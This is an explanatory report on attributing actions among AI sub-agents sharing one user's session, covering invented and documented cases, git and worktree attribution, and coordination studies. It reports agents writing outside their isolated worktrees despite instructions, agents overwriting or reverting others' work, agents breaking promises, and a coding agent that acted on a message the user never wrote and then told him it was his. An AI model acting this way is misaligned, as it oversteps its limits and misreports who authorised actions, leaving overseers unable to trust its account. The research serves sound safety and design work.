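# Attributing actions and responsibility among AI agents that share one session and one user

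## What has to be attributed when several agents act for one user

Attribution means establishing who did something, what caused it and who is responsible for it. Computer systems have long supported this with user accounts and logs, which record each change under the name of the person who signed in. Programs driven by language models now make many of these changes, and one person can run dozens of them at once under a single name. If one of them deletes the wrong file, the log records who started the work but not which program deleted the file.

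### Agents, sub-agents, sessions and credentials

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions through tools, such as editing files, running commands or calling an online service. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a single exchange with a chatbot by its repeating cycle: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Many copies of the same model with the same instructions can run at once. Reid and colleagues count each running copy as a separate agent because each has its own context, meaning the text the model can draw on at that moment (its instructions, the messages so far and the results of its tool calls).

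The user addresses the main agent, which can start sub-agents to do parts of the work. Anthropic describes the steps in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The main agent calls a tool and supplies a written brief. The software opens a fresh context containing the brief, some standing instructions and a few details about the environment, then runs a model on it, normally the same one that runs the main agent. The sub-agent works in its own loop until it returns a final message. It has most of the main agent's tools and, unless someone configures it differently, the main agent's permissions. If it uses an outside server already set up for the session, it shares the session's connection.

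Anthropic's guide for developers explains that Claude decides when to start sub-agents and how many, without the user having to ask, and that these can start others, so one prompt can produce a tree of agents. The default limits are 20 sub-agents at a time and three layers below the main agent, with no limit on the total over a session, and a separate workflow feature coordinates dozens to hundreds. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the corresponding page for the Codex coding agent, gives tighter defaults: six open agent threads, one layer, and sub-agents only when the user explicitly requests them. In March 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described the pattern as widely supported among coding agents. It is rarer elsewhere. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found few that deliberately connect agents to one another, with coding the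 clearest exception.

A session is one continuous run of work for one user, usually with one identifier in the records. A developer can run several sessions side by side that share no information, whereas a sub-agent exists inside one session. Anthropic's short training lesson *Parallel sessions and subagents* makes this distinction and adds that a session's actions are attributed in the logs to the engineer who ran it. The unit of attribution is therefore the engineer, however many agents worked in the session.

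A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent can have several principals at once. For example, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave lists Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users. A credential is the key or token that a service checks before it allows an action. The service checks only the credential, so any program that presents a valid one acts with the rights of the account behind it.

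### A deleted folder

In this invented example, an employee asks a coding agent to remove unused sample data from a project, adapt the program that reads it, and check that everything still works. The main agent, the planner, starts two sub-agents, a coder and a tester. All three use the employee's token to access the company's storage service. During the work, a folder of customer data disappears. The service's log has one line about the deletion, with the employee's name, the session number and the time.

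Suppose a complete record of the session turns up later. The employee had told the planner to leave the customer data alone. In its brief to the coder, the planner described the whole data folder as obsolete and omitted the exception, and the coder ran the deletion as instructed. The tester was creating and deleting temporary files for its checks at the time, and it reported a failure when the data went missing.

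Three things now need attributing. Execution concerns which agent performed the action, which here was the coder. Causation concerns whose choice brought the outcome about, where a "choice" is an agent's output that settled what happened next, whether or not the agent intended anything. The faulty brief is the best candidate, because the same coder with a correct brief would presumably have left the folder alone, while a different coder with the faulty brief would probably have deleted it too. Accountability concerns which person or company must answer for the loss. To keep the example simple, assume that the employer's contracts make it answerable for its customers' data however the loss came about. No agent could take the employer's place because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an AI system cannot be sanctioned, and the threats that deter people, such as dismissal or liability, do not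 apply to it.

An investigation that finds only one of these answers can leave the underlying problem unfixed. If the company establishes only which agent carried out the action, it will probably rewrite the coder's instructions, and the next faulty brief will do the same damage. If it establishes only who is accountable, it will compensate its customers without learning what to change.

Causation is the most contestable of the three, even with a complete record. For example, the coder could have listed the folder's contents before deleting them, and the employee may have mentioned the exception once, in passing, in a long message. Reid and colleagues also describe cases of "diffuse causation", where the harm results from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. In these cases, the only accurate attribution is to the whole set of agents. The researchers therefore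 suggest that organisations assign accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding a single culprit afterwards.

The word "accountability" tends to blur the distinction. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives it two senses. The first is that an individual is answerable to a proper authority for the loss or misuse of what they were entrusted with. The second is that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. For human employees with their own accounts, the two senses usually point to the same person, which may be why one word has served for both. In the example, the deletion traces to the coder, but the employer has to answer for it.

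Writers on agent systems have begun to separate these matters too, though they divide them differently. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action). *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, divides attribution more finely into who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with which tool and under whose authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a problem very close to the invented one, in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file, B deletes it, and it is unclear who is accountable. The book's remedy is to log every request between agents, with the caller's identity, the task, the token, the time and the outcome. In the invented session, such a log would show which agent executed the action and would point an investigator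 towards the planner's brief. It could not show that the employer is answerable, because that follows from the contracts and not from anything an agent did.

Good attribution lets engineers repair the part that failed, and lets whoever is on duty contain the damage by stopping the right agent or revoking the right token. It also shows people who suffered a loss who can compensate them, and gives developers an accurate account of the failure so they can learn from it.

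### Why one account and one session hide the actor

If the planner, the coder and the tester had been three employees with separate accounts, the log would have shown who deleted the folder, and an investigator could have asked that person who gave the instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how ordinary software makes this possible by linking a logged change to a session and the session to the user who signed in. In the invented session, those links still hold, but they lead to an employee who did not delete anything.

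The planner, the coder and the tester all act under the employee's identifier, so it doesn't show which of them took an action. Engineers had terms for this kind of problem before language-model agents existed. In *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging security tokens, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues provide for two ways of acting on someone's behalf, impersonation and delegation. Jones explains in the draft text that a program that impersonates a user is indistinguishable from that user within the rights the token grants, while a program acting by delegation keeps its own identity. The three agents are impersonating the employee, and their requests pass every check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that such a call is more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it looks legitimate.

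The practice seems to be common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that logs often record an agent's call in the same form as the user's own action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) draws on a survey with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. It reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents run under the identities of human users. Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, sells identity management for agents, so the percentages deserve some caution. The general pattern is still plausible, because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the reuse of human credentials by agents among common bad practices, for the same reason.

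These sources mostly address how to tell an agent from a human. Telling one sub-agent from another is harder, and a company can solve the first problem without solving the second. If the employer had given its coding agent a separate account, the log would have shown "coding agent" instead of the employee's name, but the planner, the coder and the tester would still have shared that one name. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend an identifier for each running copy, not just for each type of agent or each model, so that the actions of otherwise identical sub-agents can be told apart.

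The time of the event is a weak clue here, though it often helps where names do not. Sub-agents in Claude Code run in the background by default, alongside the main agent and each other. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code split the rebuilding of a command-line program among 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds and then worked in parallel. A log accurate to the second would do little to separate them. In the invented session, the coder and the tester were both deleting files at the time, so the one line in the storage log could describe either of them. It could also describe the planner or the employee working by hand.

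Sub-agents are often copies of one model, so their behavior may not reveal which of them took an action. People who share a password differ in habits and memory, and a colleague can often guess which of them was at the keyboard. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a sub-agent as an isolated instance of Claude with its own context, but a coder and a tester with the same model and tools could still easily produce the same deletion command. Claude Code can also start a fork, a sub-agent that begins with the entire conversation so far, so even the starting context is the same. Identifying the agent responsible may also be less useful than identifying a careless employee. A new employee has different habits, but a replacement coder running on the same model has the same flaws, which the planner and the tester may share.

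The last difficulty is that each agent sees only part of what happened. Except in a fork, the main agent passes a sub-agent only the brief and receives only its final message. The coder's context contained the brief and the deletion but not the employee's wish to keep the customer data. The tester's contained a failed check. The planner's contained both the employee's instruction and the faulty brief, so it was possible to find the mistake there, but its only record of the deletion was whatever the coder put in its final message, perhaps a line about having removed obsolete data. An employee who questions any one of the three could get an answer that fits that agent's context but is wrong about the cause. Sometimes a sub-agent sends no final message. In the run that Li and colleagues describe, 18 of the 20 sub-agents were still working when time ran out, and five of these had already written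 files to the shared workspace without reporting that they had finished.

To connect these pieces, an investigator needs the delegation chain, the recorded path of authority from the user through each agent to the action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chain with a gap. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on, and the log contains B's call but no sign that A initiated the task. The investigator in that case at least knows which agent acted, while the storage log in the invented example doesn't show even that. *SARC* warns that a summary can lose the same information later, when a workflow reduces its workers' output to a statement that "the agent" decided something.

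Having one user and one employer makes some things easier. Reid and colleagues consider both causal and principal attribution tractable when a single organisation governs all the agents, because it can require an identifier for every running copy and a log of every handoff. It could not require these of other companies' agents. The employer in the example could have required both before the session began. With only the storage log, it can tell that it is responsible for the loss, but not whether to fix the planner or the coder.

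## Parallel sub-agents that overwrite each other's files

The customer data in the invented session disappeared because of a faulty brief, but when many sub-agents edit one project at the same time, they can destroy each other's work even if every brief is sound. Li and colleagues, who described the Kimi Code run with 20 sub-agents, studied how often this happens and published results for 354 programming tasks in October 2026. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each attempted every task twice, once with the option of starting sub-agents and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. About 250 of the tasks were long, such as rebuilding a whole program from its documentation, and the other 100 or so were small repairs to existing software.

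The coding agents chose how many sub-agents to start, averaging 6.69 on easy tasks and 15.84 on hard ones. Much of the hard-task average comes from LoopsBench, a benchmark of sustained development work. Its hard tasks averaged 68.18 sub-agents, and Claude Code alone averaged about 134. The extra agents did not reliably help. Depending on the coding agent, the share of tasks fully solved ranged from 11.9 percentage points lower to 2.3 points higher than without sub-agents, while the models processed 1.4 to 3.3 times as much text. The gains were broadest on LoopsBench, so the work that benefits most from sub-agents also tends to have the most of them to tell apart.

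To find out what went wrong, two annotators independently read each of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled and compared it with the same coding agent's solo attempt. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, but the annotators had the complete record of every agent, which a user rarely has. They found 804 failures of coordination, spread over 650 runs. Li and colleagues sort them into four categories:

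| Where coordination failed | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files and environments | 267 | 33.2% | One agent overwrites another's file |
| Managing sub-agents after they start | 233 | 29.0% | Time runs out before a sub-agent finishes |
| Dividing the work | 229 | 28.5% | Too many sub-agents use up the time available |
| Passing on context | 75 | 9.3% | A brief omits a requirement |

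Li and colleagues define failures in dividing the work and in managing sub-agents as failures of the main agent. They define the largest category, failures involving shared files and environments, only as concurrent agents using the same resources without coordinating, which leaves unclear whose choice was at fault. Of the 267 failures in that category, 213 were concurrent writes, in which several agents changed the same or related files. In the other 54, one agent changed the environment that another was relying on. The hypothetical planner's mistake also occurred in real runs, which included 23 incomplete briefs.

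In 16 cases, required work had no owner. For example, when Kimi Code had to rebuild a software package, it assigned five sub-agents to parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client, but none to the core module. The finished package failed every official test. Asking which agent performed the action makes little sense here, because no agent did the missing work and an action log would have no entry for it. The cause is easier to establish, because the briefs show how the main agent divided the work, and one sub-agent reported that the missing part made full testing impossible.

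### A replaced source file and a shared test folder

In one run, Codex had to rewrite existing code in Rust. The main agent wrote the main source file, test5.rs, and some supporting files, then built the program successfully. A sub-agent later replaced test5.rs and the project's configuration file in the same output folder, using a different structure. The main agent discovered the change and had to reconcile the two versions before delivering anything. The result passed the official test.

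The sub-agent's context contained the replacement, though it may not have known that it was discarding finished work. The main agent had a record of its own version and could see that the file had changed. It could probably work out which sub-agent was responsible if only one or two were running, but the change alone would have done little to identify one among 68. A file system normally stores a file's current contents, the time of the last change and the account that owns it, and the account would be the same for both agents. The user would have received a working program and had no reason to suspect the overwrite.

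The sub-agent overwrote the files, but its choice wasn't the only one that mattered. It could have checked the folder before writing, the main agent could have told it which files to leave alone, and whoever set up the run could have given each agent a separate folder.

The other collision happened in a folder outside the project. Claude Code was rebuilding clog-cli, a tool that can produce its output as Markdown or JSON, with one sub-agent working on each format. Each sub-agent needed a small set of files with known contents to test its code, and each created them at /tmp/t1, in the computer's temporary folder, after deleting whatever was there. The Markdown sub-agent created its test data, the JSON sub-agent replaced it, and the Markdown sub-agent unknowingly continued with the wrong data.

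The JSON sub-agent saw no sign of a problem, because its command had worked and its data was in place. The Markdown sub-agent's context showed that it had created the right data, so if a test then gave an odd result, it would naturally have suspected a bug in its own code. The main agent would have learned of the collision only if a sub-agent had mentioned it, and neither had noticed it. The file system held one ordinary folder containing the JSON sub-agent's data. To discover what had happened, someone had to put both sub-agents' commands in chronological order, which the annotators could do but the user probably could not.

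If the Markdown output had turned out wrong, an investigator looking at the code would have found that the Markdown sub-agent wrote it. The JSON sub-agent had replaced the data, but only because the two happened to choose the same file name and run in that order. In the opposite order, the Markdown sub-agent would have replaced the JSON sub-agent's data. Either sub-agent would have worked correctly alone, so the best explanation is that both treated a shared folder as private. This is a small example of what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation.

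Li and colleagues mention a stranger case, in which a sub-agent replaced the computer's copy of git, the program that keeps a project's history. Later checks in the same run used the modified version. Anyone investigating the run with git on that computer would also have relied on it.

### What git records under one name

When one agent overwrites another agent's file, the earlier contents are lost, and the result is identical to a file that the second agent wrote alone. Programmers use git to keep a record of earlier versions. Each git commit stores a snapshot of the project with an author's name, a time and a short message, and the command "git blame" shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

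Git does not record what happens between commits, however. If the Codex sub-agent had replaced the main agent's file before anyone committed it, the git history would contain only the sub-agent's version. The author's name on a commit is also only text, which git normally takes from a setting on the computer, so every agent commits under the employee's name unless someone changes that setting. Giving each agent its own name would not fully solve this, because git records the name of whichever agent ran the commit command. When a main agent commits its sub-agents' work, "git blame" attributes all of it to the main agent.

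A commit message can make matters worse. In *claude code ate my repo*, a programmer describes running ten Claude Code sessions at once on the same repository (a project folder and its git history). These were separate sessions, not sub-agents, but they had the same problem because they shared one index, the file in which git lists what the next commit will contain. At 3:33 one morning, a commit with the message "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files" removed about 875 files. The session that made the commit had been about audio transcription, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

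According to the post, git commands from different sessions had collided and left the index missing or damaged. An automatic script then added one newly edited file, creating an index that contained only that file. Another script committed the result, which recorded every other file as deleted because Git treats files missing from the index as deletions. A language model wrote the commit message from the list of changes, so the accident looked like routine tidying. The programmer restored everything from the previous commit.

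The transcripts show which session made the commit, but the post does not identify the sessions whose commands collided. Claude made the diagnosis by reading transcripts of its own sessions, so the collision is best treated as the likely explanation. Judging by the commit record alone, the change would have looked like a deliberate clean-up by the programmer.

### Separate worktrees

The programmer decided to give each session its own worktree from then on. A worktree is an extra folder that has its own copy of the project's files and its own branch, or line of commits, but shares the project's history. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code sub-agent starts in the main agent's current folder unless someone sets it to use a worktree.

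Worktrees would have prevented the Codex overwrite. The sub-agent would have changed its own copy of test5.rs, both versions would have survived, and git would probably have reported a conflict when someone tried to combine them. Worktrees also help identify which agent made a change, because a change in one agent's folder presumably came from that agent. Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation*, the documentation of a system that coordinates several agents, describes the further step of setting the git author name in each worktree to the agent's own identifier, so that "git blame" shows which agent made a commit. This is a simple fix for the shared name, but it removes the employee's name from the author field, so something else has to connect the agent to a person.

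Worktrees would not have prevented the collision over /tmp/t1 or the replacement of the git program, because both happened outside the project folder. Worktrees of the same project still share several things, according to Anthropic's page on them, including the .git directory that holds their history. In a bug report about the code editor Cursor, *Agent modifies git internal files outside workspace, corrupting worktree references*, a user describes an agent that overwrote files in that directory and broke the links between worktrees. Worktrees also share saved approvals, so if a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command in one worktree, the approval applies in all the repository's other worktrees, even after the first is removed. An agent can therefore act on permission the user gave while working with a different agent.

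Isolation has also failed, as the makers of both Claude Code and Cursor acknowledge. In its notes for the week of August 3–7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) writes that isolation now blocks shell commands and redirected git commands that reach the main checkout, the project's original working folder, including those from sub-agents. Before that update, isolated sessions and their sub-agents could run destructive git commands there, according to *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). A copy of Anthropic's release notes, *Compare Versions*, lists a separate fix for sub-agents in background sessions that got past the isolation check and wrote to the shared folder.

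Some of the gap remains by design. According to Anthropic, the checks look at the path of an edit, the folder a command runs in and the text of the command, but they do not track which files a command writes. So a sub-agent can still copy a file into the main checkout with an ordinary copy command, unless the user's permission or sandbox settings prevent it.

Cursor's protection was weaker in early 2026. In *Parallel agents writes to the root repository instead of the worktree* (2026), a user reports that an agent wrote to the original folder and, when asked why, said that its instructions had told it to stay in the worktree. A reply on behalf of the Cursor team confirmed that isolation depended on those instructions and that the tools did not enforce it. Another reply, in *Multi-agent copy from worktree*, also called the behavior a known issue.

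Aident AI's *Claude Code Subagents Sharing a Worktree?* summarises a bug report about Claude Code version 2.1.223, which was released after the August fix. In that report, sub-agents with separate worktrees changed one another's working folder four times. This is weaker evidence because the account is second-hand, and Aident AI warns that the report does not prove a general defect.

These failures matter for attribution because, with separate worktrees, people are likely to infer which agent made a change from the folder it is in. That inference is wrong when a sub-agent writes outside its worktree. If it deleted a file in the main checkout, for example, the deletion would look like the work of the main agent or the employee.

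### Merged edits and labels for people and agents

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) keeps the agents in one workspace and merges their edits character by character, normally within two seconds. The merge is meant to preserve both agents' text, but Cho and Lee note that the result may not work as a program. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, both versions remain and the code fails to compile. AgentRoom therefore also lets an agent claim a file before editing it, rejects the claim if another agent already holds the file, and keeps an append-only log of messages.

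Cho and Lee use a simple model to estimate how often agents would collide without claims. If each of N agents picks one of K files at random, the probability that at least two pick the same file is 1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K). This is 20% for two agents and five files, and about 87% for 20 agents and 100 files. Real agents do not pick at random. A main agent can lower the risk by assigning different files to its sub-agents, but a shared task can raise it by leading them all to edit the same central files.

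In the main comparison, two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger in ten minutes, and another run of the model graded the code from 0 to 1. The average was 0.669 with AgentRoom and 0.544 for a single agent. When the two agents worked in separate folders, the average was 0.456. The software combined their files afterwards and kept the newer version of any file that both had written, so one agent's server.ts replaced the other's without warning. Separate folders can therefore merely postpone an overwrite, depending on how the files are combined. Automatic merging without claims or messages averaged 0.575, which suggests that most of the benefit came from coordination, though each average rests on 32 runs or fewer.

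The grades measured the quality of the code, not whether anyone could tell who wrote it. AgentRoom's claims and messages help with attribution because they record which agent said it would edit which file. They are not proof, because an agent can write to a file without claiming it. Merging also complicates attribution. Cho and Lee show a line of code that contains insertions from both agents, but "git blame" can give only one commit for the line.

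A simpler remedy is to name the person and the agent together. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a template for project wikis that people and AI agents maintain jointly. Every entry in the wiki's log starts with a line such as "by: Maria Lopez via Claude Code". The person's name comes from the git settings, so the agent does not have to supply it. Each entry gets its own commit, so "git blame" works entry by entry. This links each entry to a responsible person, which Marcus's author names do not, and separates what an agent wrote from what the employee wrote by hand.

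However, the label names only the product, so the planner, the coder and the tester would all have signed as the employee "via Claude Code". It would be easy to add an identifier for each sub-agent, but each agent would still write its own label, and the convention covers entries in the wiki's log, not every change to a file. Neither sub-agent in the clog-cli run had any reason to log that it had cleared out a temporary folder.

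Giving each sub-agent its own container (a sealed-off environment with its own temporary files) would have prevented that collision. To explain it afterwards, an investigator needs a chronological record of every sub-agent's commands, made by the software that runs them. Logs kept by outside services would not help, because the folder was on the local machine. Showing agents the command record while they work might also let them notice a collision before it does harm.

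## Two agents whose work passes alone and fails together

Separate folders can stop one agent from destroying another's files, but the finished pieces may still not fit together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a set of 155 programming tasks, to study this problem. Each task has an existing software project and two requirements, written as if two developers had made separate requests. One developer who knew both requirements could satisfy them together, but in most of the experiments each agent sees only one, and software combines the results afterwards.

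### Contradictory and complementary pairs

In 85 of the tasks, the two requirements are "contradictory", meaning that they involve changes to the same code and their natural solutions clash. For example, Ansible, a tool for managing computers, has a function that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. One requirement is to reject accented letters and words reserved by Python, such as True. The other is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as foo.bar. The function can meet both requirements by splitting a name at the dots and applying the stricter rules to each part.

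Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 attempted this task at the same time without knowing about each other. One rewrote the body of the function without adding the new option, and the other added the option to the old body. Each version passed the tests for its own requirement. Git reported a conflict, and no automatic merge passed both sets of tests.

The other 70 tasks are "complementary". The agents build parts that depend on each other, so they have to agree on an interface, the names and data formats the parts use to exchange information. One task involves Vuls, a program that checks devices for known security flaws. One agent has to make it recognise a FortiSwitch network switch and produce a standard name for the hardware, and the other has to make it choose the right software names based on that hardware name. When the two agents worked without knowing about each other, the one responsible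 for the software names also built the hardware name. Their edits overlapped, and keeping both would have listed the hardware twice. The same task succeeded when the agents knew only that another agent was working on a related requirement.

### Results with one agent and with two

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 of the contradictory tasks and 35 of the complementary ones, under several arrangements:

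| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks solved | Complementary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% |
| One agent delegating to two sub-agents | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents in turn, the later one continuing from the earlier one's code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requirements | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
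| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The drop from 62% to 16% is far too large to be chance. The difference between 62% and 58% could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so delegation may have had little effect on Claude Opus 4.8. But across six combinations of a coding agent and an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), delegation lowered the average from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

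Most of these arrangements model separate principals, such as two developers who each have an agent and don't know about each other's request. The delegating arrangement is the closest to one user's session, because a main agent receives both requirements and briefs two sub-agents. But it is more rigid than a normal session, because the main agent had to start exactly two sub-agents, one for each requirement, and could not edit files itself. The unaware arrangement can also occur when one user runs two separate sessions.

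### Which agent is responsible?

Mediratta and colleagues examined every failed run by the single agent and by the agents that worked in parallel. Ordinary programming mistakes caused 92% of the single agent's failures. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. The researchers did not classify the delegating agent's failures, so it is unclear how many were of this kind.

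Better individual work does not solve the problem. In another experiment, each agent could run the tests for its own requirement while it worked. Each agent's half of a contradictory task passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the combined code passed the joint tests only 38% of the time. A single agent with access to all the tests solved 98% of the same tasks.

When two agents' patches (sets of edits) fail only in combination, blaming whichever agent wrote last can be arbitrary. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which two agents edit a price service. One agent speeds it up by adding a cache, a store of recently used prices, and changes the existing update function to clear outdated entries. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Git merges the two patches without a conflict, but the program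 then returns an old price of 100 when the correct price is 80. Whichever patch was merged last would appear to have broken the program, even though the merged code is the same in either order.

When the agents take turns, the later agent is a better candidate for responsibility because it can read the earlier agent's code. In ParallACT, the later agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks. The first agent's requirement passed in 37% of runs with such an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one.

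The merge is a sensible place to repair these failures, but blaming whoever merged the work is less convincing. ParallACT tried three ways of combining the halves: applying both sets of edits, an ordinary git merge, and a small language model for resolving conflicts. All three failed in the cases at issue. Every contradictory task has a joint solution, so a more capable merger given both requirements could have found one, but in the Ansible example it would have had to write a third version of the function. The merging software may also detect no problem. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the halves merged cleanly but used different names or data formats.

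In a one-user session, whoever divided the work is usually the best candidate for responsibility for the joint failure. Li and colleagues' list of coordination failures includes a "missing interface contract", where sub-agents build related components without agreeing how they should interact. ParallACT gives some evidence that missing information matters a great deal. When each agent received the other's requirement, a way to send messages and an instruction to solve both requirements jointly, success on contradictory tasks was 56%, compared with 16% for unaware agents. If a main agent knew both requirements but told each sub-agent only one, its instructions are a plausible cause of the failure. By the same reasoning, the user may be responsible if they split the work between two sessions.

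A written interface contract would make it clearer where the fault lies. A sub-agent that departed from the contract would be at fault, but if both sub-agents followed it and their parts still did not fit, the fault would be in the contract. *AECP* (2026) describes two systems that share such contracts among agents while the agents work, though one of them detects a departure only where a test uses the affected code.

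Informal agreements between agents are less helpful. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents separate features to build and let them exchange messages. Some agents broke explicit promises, and in those cases the message log points to one agent. But in ParallACT, 61% of the contradictory runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes both agents edited the same function to implement the design they had agreed on. An agent can therefore follow the agreement and still contribute to the failure. Agents also left about a third of the messages unread, and a log of which messages each agent read would at least show which agent had the information in time.

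If neither agent knew about the other and each one's work was sound, the most accurate finding is that neither made a mistake. Both agents' choices still helped cause the failure, because either agent could have prevented it by writing different code. This is another case of what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. A useful finding would also state what neither agent knew.

Investigators should still be careful before concluding that nobody made a mistake. Xia and colleagues count a failure as interference only if a test passes with each patch alone and fails with both together. At first, they tested each patch alone only on its own task, so when a patch broke the other task's tests by itself, they blamed the merge. ParallACT also judges each half by the tests for its own requirement, so a half that passes alone might still have broken something else.

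After Xia and colleagues corrected their procedure, only one of 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, showed interference. When they constructed incompatible changes, 105 of 108 runs did. They suggest that the real changes rarely clashed because developers and reviewers had already made them compatible. The rule may also lower the count because, as written, it excludes any test of a new feature that fails with the other patch alone because that patch lacks the feature. Neither figure measures how often the problem occurs while agents are working, and neither does ParallACT, because its tasks were chosen to require coordination. The risk presumably grows with the number of agents, since 20 sub-agents form 190 pairs, and some failures may occur only when three or more changes are combined.

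### Edit history and overwriting

Mediratta and colleagues expected agents to take more care with each other's work if they could see who had changed what. They tested this in the arrangements where agents took turns. Every agent after the first was told that another agent had already worked on the project. Some could see only the current files, while others could also use git to look through the earlier agent's edits.

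The history made things worse. Agents removed at least half of the lines their predecessor had just added in 30% of handoffs with the history, compared with 15% without it. In runs with four alternating turns, an agent could also restore its own lines after the other had removed them. This happened in 39% of those runs with the history and 15% without it. Both increases are too large to plausibly be chance. The history also made it easier to bring back old code. Agents used git's checkout or revert commands in 31% of restorations with the history and 7% without it.

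The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents with access to the history often compared their predecessor's edits with their own requirement, concluded that the edits were a failed attempt at it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behavior and extended it. This explanation is less certain than the counts, but it is plausible because the instructions told the agent to continue from the current state of the files and never mentioned that the other agent had a different requirement. An agent that knew only its own task could reasonably assume that its predecessor had worked on the same one.

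History hurt the final result less than the rise in overwriting might suggest. With a single handoff, it lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory tasks from 54% to 50%, which could be chance, and left its success on complementary tasks unchanged. The open-weight models' average on contradictory tasks fell more clearly, from 60% to 53%. With four turns, history did not consistently lower success.

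A misunderstanding about what the earlier edits were for seems a better explanation than a general bias against other models' work, though such a bias might also have contributed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. On average, the models rated the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's. But Claude Opus 4.7, the tested model most closely related to the one in ParallACT, raised its scores for work labelled as its own without reliably lowering them for work labelled as another model's. The experiment also involved no code.

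If so, a history that explains the purpose of each edit should do less harm and might help. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*. They took large patches in which coding agents had broken existing features, and split each into small commits with messages describing their purpose. Other agents then tried to repair the damage, using this history and a pointer to the commit that had probably caused it. Four of the six models succeeded more often than they had without the history, including Nemotron, which improved from 30.8% to 36.0%. The pointer may account for part of the gain, and repairing a bug is a different task from building on another agent's work.

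The added history had drawbacks here too. With it, five of the six models broke passing tests more often, and a misleading commit message led one agent to keep doubting a correct repair.

A runnable test can convey the purpose of earlier work more reliably than a message. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a small experiment with 14 pairs of features, the number of pairs solved rose from five to eight when one agent left the next a test that the first agent's feature had to keep passing. On two other sets of tasks, the same method solved one pair fewer.

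These results make it less likely that attribution alone will improve coordination. An investigator needs to know which agent made an edit, but an agent that is about to change the code mainly needs to know which requirement the edit serves and whether that requirement still applies. A label such as "by: Maria Lopez via Claude Code" identifies the person and the product but doesn't include the purpose of the edit. In a one-user session, the main agent could easily supply the purpose because it wrote the briefs. If the planner in the invented session had attached its brief to each of the coder's commits, the tester could have seen what the changes were for.

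## A coding agent that took its own messages for the user's

An agent can explain the purpose of an edit only if it knows whose instruction it was following. Claude Code sometimes gets this wrong. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from Dwyer's use of the program in late January.

In the first, he asked Claude to run a preview of an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five real ones. Then a message that Dwyer had not written appeared: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Claude followed it and published the draft with all five errors. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then offered to fix the errors, corrected them and published the article again.

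In the second case, Claude had searched for cheap flights, failed to find some of the routes, and asked whether to run the search again. The next message, again not from Dwyer, thanked Claude for its help, picked out a good price from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, and promised to check the Paris route by hand.

The damage was small, and Dwyer fixed it quickly. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts months earlier, so nothing stopped the agent from publishing. The agent clearly performed the action, but who caused it and who authorised it depend on who wrote the message. If Dwyer wrote it, he did both. If he didn't, nobody authorised the publication, and a record based on Claude's account would wrongly show that he had.

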